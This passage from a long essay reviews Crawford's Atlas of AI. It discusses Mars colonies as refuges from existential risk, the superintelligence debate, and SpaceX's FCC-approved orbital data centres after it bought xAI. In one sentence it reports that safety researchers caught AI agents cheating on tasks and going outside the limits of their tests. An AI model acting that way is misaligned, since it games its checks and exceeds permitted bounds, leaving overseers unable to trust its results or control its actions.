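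A city on Mars could survive an asteroid strike on Earth, and the journey of several months would make a good quarantine against a plague, but the city would offer less protection from a hostile superintelligence. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in ten from AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a million from asteroids and comets. On those figures, pandemics are the best reason to build the city, since it would do least about AI, the largest danger. According to a 2017 Vanity Fair article by Maureen Dowd, Musk told Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, that Mars would give humanity a "bolt-hole" if AI turned on it. Hassabis replied that the AI would follow people to Mars.

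Torres (2018), in *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, goes further, arguing that settlement could make annihilation more likely. A longer version appeared the same year in the journal *Futures*. As people spread out, Torres argues, their bodies, cultures and beliefs would diverge until they were in effect different species. They would live too far apart for any one government to keep the peace, or for the groups to be sure of one another's intentions. Each group would have reason to strike first, as Thomas Hobbes thought people would without a state, and weapons that could destroy a world. Torres concludes that every second of delay in colonizing space is "immensely desirable".

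The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) replied in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He accepts that anyone planning humanity's future should consider the risk of suffering on a vast scale, but he finds the Hobbesian picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive". He worries more that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

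Neither argument settles much about Mars in this century. Torres's wars require many independent civilizations with the means to destroy planets. Ćirković's title is right in the long run, because the brightening Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years, but that is no reason to hurry. Torres's argument does raise a problem for Musk, who counts a Mars city as a success only once it could survive without supply ships. Until then the city would die with Earth, but a city that could survive alone would also be independent enough to become an enemy.

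Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, doubts that anyone could build such a city. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he cites the radiation, poisonous soil and near absence of air on Mars, and notes that Earth was more habitable even just after the asteroid strike that killed the dinosaurs. This objection is stronger than Crawford's because it doesn't depend on Musk's motives. It also suggests that well-stocked shelters on Earth would protect people from many of the same disasters for much less money.

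The philosopher Konrad Szocik asks of space colonies meant as refuges, "A refuge for whom?" Ćirković, in *We the Living*, has little patience with the question and accuses Rubenstein and like-minded critics of "circumventing" physical and biological reality. A refuge on Mars would save the species but almost nobody living on Earth when disaster struck. Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much people owe to generations who would otherwise never exist. Derek Parfit, who did much to make this a subject in philosophy, thought that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all the lives to come. Crawford focuses on the people who bear the burdens now and doesn't say how much future people should count.

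### Superintelligence and the "metaphysical twins"

Crawford discusses superintelligence in the book's conclusion, starting from an idea she developed with the historian Alex Campolo. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) noticed that AI researchers kept describing deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, as magic, alchemy or a "black art", because it predicted so well and nobody could fully explain why. The sociologist Max Weber had characterized the modern world by its confidence that no mysterious forces exist and that people can in principle master everything by calculation, but deep learning is a form of calculation that seems to bring the mystery back.

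They argue that this becomes dangerous when companies and governments apply it to people, for example to guess someone's sexual orientation from a photograph. The air of magic makes the system hard to question, its apparent accuracy gives it authority, and its makers escape responsibility for what it does. Thomasen and Kellen (2025), in *Smoke & Mirrors*, treat the talk of magic as a strategy for avoiding this responsibility.

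In *Atlas of AI*, Crawford adds that enchanted determinism comes in a utopian and a dystopian form. Utopians expect AI to solve every problem, while dystopians blame algorithms as if they acted independently and, at the extreme, fear superintelligence. She calls the two views "metaphysical twins" because both sides locate power in the technology and ignore the institutions behind it. She complains that people who fear superintelligence rarely consider how many others "are already dominated" by computing systems.

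The two views do resemble each other, and the same person often holds both. As Torres points out in Current Affairs, many of those who think superintelligence is the greatest danger also expect a friendly one to bring utopia. But someone who thinks AI will save or destroy humanity depending on who builds it, and how carefully, is not a determinist, because they believe that human decisions matter enormously. Crawford also includes the disaster in her definition, describing superintelligence as the theory that a machine intelligence could emerge "that will ultimately dominate or destroy humans". Nick Bostrom, whose book she cites, defines it only as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field, and argues separately about what it would do to people.

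Crawford doesn't connect any of this with the coda, beyond writing that the ideology of the space projects is "deeply interconnected" with that of the AI industry. A reader could infer one link, the appeal to inevitability. Bezos told Boyle that moving into space is "not something that we can choose to do" but something people must do, which is very close to the attitude Crawford attacks in AI companies. The enchantment doesn't apply to rockets, since engineers know why they fly.

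Rubenstein and Becker each make a connection that Crawford leaves out. In *Astrotopia* (2022), Rubenstein argues that the corporate space race continues an old Christian story about a promised land and humanity's dominion over nature. That would explain why its promoters so often sound like preachers, without guessing what Bezos fears. Becker links space directly to AI. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) describes Becker's target as an "ideology of technological salvation". Its believers think that if people can get AI to share human goals, technology will take care of the rest, including an "immortal future in space".

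In June 2025 Farrell doubted that current methods would produce self-improving AI any time soon, but events since then have made it harder to treat such fears as mere myth. By December 2026, AI systems could finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved since 1859. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software that checks every step of a proof, certified this one as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Safety researchers have also caught AI agents cheating on tasks and going outside the limits of their tests. None of this proves that superintelligence is coming or that it would be hostile, but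 it is evidence about machines that people can weigh without believing in magic.

Crawford would probably answer as she does in *Atlas of AI* when discussing AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, "This is not magic; it is statistical analysis at scale." She made the same point in March 2026, when she told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that AI agents are "statistical probability at scale" and completely different from human intelligence (Ahmed, 2026, *AI is capable of remarkable feats. And has the power to kill*). This reply is weak because a description of how a system works puts no limit on what it can do, and a proof is valid even if a statistical system produced it.

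Her other answer, which concerns accountability, is better. In Barcelona, by Ahmed's account, she talked about danger without discussing superintelligence. She asked her audience to imagine agents on the battlefield, and described a "shell game" in which the designer, the company that deploys the system, its client and the user can each say that someone else is responsible. She wants regulators to insist on a clear chain of accountability. Many people who fear superintelligence want that too, but they doubt that it would be enough. Crawford asks of AI systems, "Whom do these systems serve?", while they fear a system that no longer serves anyone.

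## How the space companies and the AI industry are connected

In the coda's one sentence about AI, Crawford claims that the ideology of the space projects is "deeply interconnected" with that of the AI industry. She argued in 2021 that the two industries shared money and beliefs, but she said almost nothing about shared machines, which have since become by far the most important connection.

### Money and beliefs in 2021

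Crawford writes that a few men are running a private space race with fortunes made in technology, helped by public knowledge, facilities and funding. This is plainly true of Blue Origin. In 2017 Bezos said he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund it, and after his own flight in July 2021 he thanked Amazon's workers and customers because "you guys paid for all of this". SpaceX fits less well. Musk put in roughly $100 million from the sale of PayPal, but the company nearly went bankrupt in 2008, and a $1.6 billion NASA contract to carry cargo to the space station kept it going. That was public money, but NASA got its cargo delivered in return. PayPal wasn't an AI company, and Amazon counts as one only in Crawford's broad sense, which includes its warehouses.

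Crawford had less evidence for shared beliefs, since the main text of the coda quotes nobody on AI. She also left out shared infrastructure, though there were already examples that a book following AI from the lithium mine to the warehouse could have used. Amazon's cloud division was renting out ground stations to satellite operators. In October 2020 Microsoft, where Crawford is a researcher, announced that SpaceX's Starlink satellites would connect its portable data centres.

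### SpaceX becomes an AI company

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked for permission to launch up to one million satellites carrying computers for AI. It applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio frequencies that American satellites use. Three days later, SpaceX announced that it was buying xAI, Musk's AI company (Milbank, *Space Business Review*, 2026). Space Coast Daily's *SpaceX Acquires xAI* (2026) valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion.

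Crawford described software fortunes paying for rockets, but since the merger, a rocket company has been paying for AI. SpaceX also sells to the AI industry. According to Converge Digest's *Orbital data centers*, SpaceX's AI arm has agreed to give Anthropic access to Colossus 1, a supercomputer that xAI built in Memphis.

Crawford discussed that site in spring 2026 in a public conversation with the architect Marina Otero Verzier, published by Harvard Design Magazine as *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*. She said xAI couldn't draw enough power from the grid, so it brought in gas turbines that emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde in a historically Black community where many children already have asthma. SpaceX now owns xAI, which ties a space company to harm on Earth more directly than anything in the coda does.

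SpaceX's application also supplies the evidence of shared belief that the coda lacked. SpaceX describes the satellites as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, considering what signals other civilizations might send, ranked them by how much energy they used. A Type II civilization uses the entire output of its star. SpaceX says it aims to add 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit every year. One year's worth would use only about one four-quadrillionth of the Sun's output, but the reasoning is the same as in Bezos's argument for growth beyond Earth, applied to computer chips.

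The government has also adopted this language. When the FCC approved the plan, its chairman, Brendan Carr, said, "America is leading the world into the era of super intelligence" (Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026)). SpaceX was more cautious with its investors, warning them that its orbital computing was unproven and might never be commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Daily News Feed* (2026). This warning is hard to dispute, though such warnings are routine because companies that sell shares have to list their risks.

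### What the regulator approved

The FCC granted SpaceX's application for the system, which the company calls Starmind, on 25 November 2026. *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that the licence requires one satellite in orbit by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX had asked to be exempt from deployment deadlines and to use orbits as high as 2,000 kilometres, but the FCC capped the altitude at 1,002. The satellites would be 70 to 75 metres across, about the length of a jumbo jet, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

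The FCC's decision is less final than the number in the headlines makes it sound. Canales (2026) points out in *Starmind* that the FCC accepted SpaceX's plan for avoiding debris only below 600 kilometres, and that SpaceX's layout puts nearly all the satellites above that. The agency also put off deciding whether SpaceX may leave dead satellites in high orbits or send them into orbit around the Sun. On the other hand, SpaceX doesn't have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to build the system, and it can meet the first deadline with a single satellite. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned against the licence and lost, but these points concern what the order contains. His conclusion that SpaceX will get no further than a pilot fleet is more open to argument.

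Crawford's "tech billionaires" may share an ideology, but they are also competitors. The satellite subsidiary of Amazon, which Bezos founded, was among the petitioners against Musk's Starmind. In March 2026 Bezos's space company, Blue Origin, applied to launch up to 51,600 data centre satellites of its own, under the name Project Sunrise. By late November the FCC had approved only SpaceX's system.

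Blue Origin is some way behind SpaceX. It missed the 2024 target for Moon flights that Crawford mentions. New Glenn, the rocket its lunar landers need, did not reach orbit until January 2025. A year later the company suspended its tourist flights from West Texas for at least two years to concentrate on the Moon. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), New Glenn can lift 45 tonnes to low orbit, compared with 150 to 200 for Starship, the larger rocket SpaceX is developing. Blue Origin has also shelved work on making New Glenn's upper stage reusable, and without that it has little chance of matching Starship's costs.

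### How a data centre would work in orbit

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published its assessment in May 2026. This assessment is the most useful starting point because it includes the assumptions behind its answers.

The attraction is nearly constant sunlight, because a satellite can follow an orbit that stays above the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night.

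Getting rid of heat is harder. On the ground, air or water carries heat away from the chips. In orbit, the surrounding vacuum insulates them, as it does in a thermos flask, and heat can leave only as infrared light. The amount a surface emits rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. A panel at 30°C radiates about 850 watts per square metre from its two sides combined, so a gigawatt of computing would need more than a square kilometre of radiators. Forethought still thinks cooling is manageable, because carbon-fibre radiators run warmer than those on the International Space Station could shed at least 13 times as much heat per kilogram and would make up only 2 to 5 per cent of the total cost. Nobody has flown such radiators on the scale required.

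Radiation also seems tolerable, at least in low orbits. Google tested one of its AI chips and found no permanent failures at about 20 times the dose a shielded chip would receive in five years at 550 kilometres. But the dose rises with altitude, and most of Starmind would fly higher.

Broken chips are a bigger problem because nobody can go up and replace them. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent fail each year, a rate based on a large cluster run by Meta. At that rate, 62 per cent (0.91⁵) would still work after five years, and the panels and radiators serving the rest would be useless. The satellites would also have trouble training large models, since that requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly and the laser links between satellites are far too slow. They are better suited to running models that are already trained.

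Whether any of this pays depends mostly on launch prices. These are Forethought's estimates of the five-year cost of one gigawatt, with the chips at $25.6 billion in every case.

| Type of data centre | Total cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | 37.6 |
| On Earth, own solar power and batteries | 42.5 |
| On Earth, own solar power and gas | 36.8 |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | 48.2 |
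| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | 35.0 |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | 30.3 |

A launch now costs about $1,500 per kilogram, so even the most expensive orbital case in the table assumes that price falls by a factor of six. Launching a medium-sized Google data centre would cost $100 billion at the January 2026 prices in Prospect's *Why tech billionaires dream of servers in the sky* (2026), and $5 billion at $100 per kilogram. Forethought thinks Starship could reach $100 per kilogram if SpaceX flew each rocket about ten times, but by December 2026 Starship had reached orbit only twice.

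Even then the savings would be modest, because the chips cost the same everywhere. At $100 per kilogram, computing in orbit would be 5 per cent cheaper than the cheapest option on Earth, and at $50 it would be 18 per cent cheaper. Forethought is also more optimistic than most. In four independent models that Canales reviewed, computing in orbit costs from one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground.

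Orbital data centres would also require many launches. In Forethought's faster scenario, reaching 100 gigawatts in orbit takes a little over 10,000 flights. SpaceX wants to add that much every year, which would mean launching more than one Starship an hour. Regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 launches a year. Forethought concludes that orbital data centres probably won't provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030, but could account for much of the computing capacity companies build in the decade after. That seems fair, though the later forecast depends on Starship, whose upper stage SpaceX had not yet reused when Forethought was writing.

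### Escape, or just cheaper electricity?

The Prospect column interprets these plans much as Crawford interpreted the rockets, arguing that billionaires who talk about space want "a world without obligations to governments, neighbours or fellow citizens". It praises *Atlas of AI* for asking where AI physically is but doesn't mention the coda. *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* (Tsui and Martin, 2026), an essay for Internet Policy Review, reports that local opposition blocked or stalled 48 American data centre projects, worth $156 billion, in 2025. Satellites might let companies avoid such opposition.

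There is good evidence that avoiding approvals on the ground is part of the appeal of putting data centres in orbit. Forethought, which does not oppose the industry, lists one advantage as dealing with a single set of regulators once, while every data centre on the ground needs several layers of approval. Connecting a data centre to the grid can take five years.

But the Prospect column also says it matters very little whether data centres in space are practical, because their importance is as a signal of what AI's owners want. That makes the theory too easy to hold, because the satellites can be read as a fantasy of escape if they fail and as an actual escape if they succeed. If launches become cheap enough, the cost of electricity is a sufficient motive. A company can want a solar panel that produces four times as much power in orbit without wanting to get away from other people. SpaceX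 also has a largely separate motive, since it sells launches and a million satellites would give Starship an enormous amount of work.

One way to separate the motives is to watch what companies do if launches stay expensive. If they build data centres in orbit at a loss, cost can't be the reason. In the Harvard conversation, Crawford worried that data centres "will simply move elsewhere" when a government regulates them. Otero Verzier, who worked on Chile's national plan for data centres, answered that people there had feared losing them to Argentina or Mexico, but the companies stayed, partly because they valued the stability. Chile's experience suggests that regulation alone is unlikely to push companies into orbit.

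The plans to put data centres in orbit also answer some of Crawford's complaints. She objects that data centres drain wetlands, raise electricity bills and pollute the air around them. A satellite does none of this while it is running. If people in Memphis object to turbines next door, moving the computers into orbit gives them much of what they asked for. The move is also a way of meeting obligations, so it would be odd to call it an escape from them.

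Crawford touched on the subject only briefly at Harvard. After Otero Verzier mentioned laboratories working on orbiting data centres, Crawford said that they had both visited such labs and that "thanks to Elon Musk, those projects are getting a lot of resources". She didn't say whether the projects confirmed her coda or whether she thought they would work.

Crawford also said there that the data centre is the part of AI people can resist, because it is the one physical thing they can see and point to, whereas the software in their workplaces is much harder to fight. She didn't apply this to satellites, but Tsui and Martin do. They ask whether people will stop caring about what AI is used for once it no longer affects their utility bills. Their example is Ypsilanti Township in Michigan, which opposed a data centre partly because it would serve nuclear research at Los Alamos. Moving the computers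 to orbit would remove the noise and the fumes, but the township would also lose its say over the research. This argument is better than the one about billionaires' motives because it holds even if SpaceX cares only about the price of electricity.

### What would still come from Earth

A data centre in orbit would need the same chips as one on the ground, from the same mines and factories. In Forethought's middle case, the chips make up nearly three-quarters of the cost. An orbital data centre would probably need more of other materials, because Forethought expects a satellite's panels and radiators to last only five years, while a building on Earth can last 20 years and have its chips replaced. Crawford complains that old chips become electronic waste after three or four years. Most chips in orbit would burn up in the atmosphere, and nobody could recover the metals. So the mining that Crawford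 describes in "Earth" would continue, and might grow.

Computing in orbit could save more carbon dioxide than the launch fuel emits. A Starship burns roughly 1,000 tonnes of methane, which produces about 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In Forethought's slower scenario, each launch carries a little under 4 megawatts of computing. Powering the same computing on the ground with an efficient gas plant would emit about 13,000 tonnes a year, so the satellites would make up for the fuel in about three months. This estimate leaves out the emissions from building the satellites and the effects of soot high in the atmosphere, but on carbon alone, SpaceX's claim to an environmental advantage is plausible.

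The satellites' return is more worrying. If a million satellites lasted five years and SpaceX brought them all down, around 550 would burn up every day, leaving metal particles in the upper atmosphere. Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, wanted a thorough review of this and of the effects of so many launches before any approval. A million satellites would also be about 50 times the number in orbit now, and a collision between two could produce fragments that destroy others. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the approval, because the satellites would spoil both research and the public's view of the night sky. These harms fit Crawford's definition of extraction quite well, even though nobody is mining in space, because they fall on people who have no share in the business.

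The FCC ruled that effects on the environment and astronomy were outside its jurisdiction. According to Pultarova's *Pollution and collision risks* (2026), opponents are looking for ways to overturn the decision. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses the launches, could consider the environment. But Akin Gump's *Space Law Regulation and Policy Update* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would let it exempt some commercial space licences from 13 federal laws, including the one that requires environmental reviews. Crawford wrote that space symbolizes an escape from regulation. SpaceX did apply for a licence, as the law requires, but the FCC granted it and declined to examine most of the critics' concerns.
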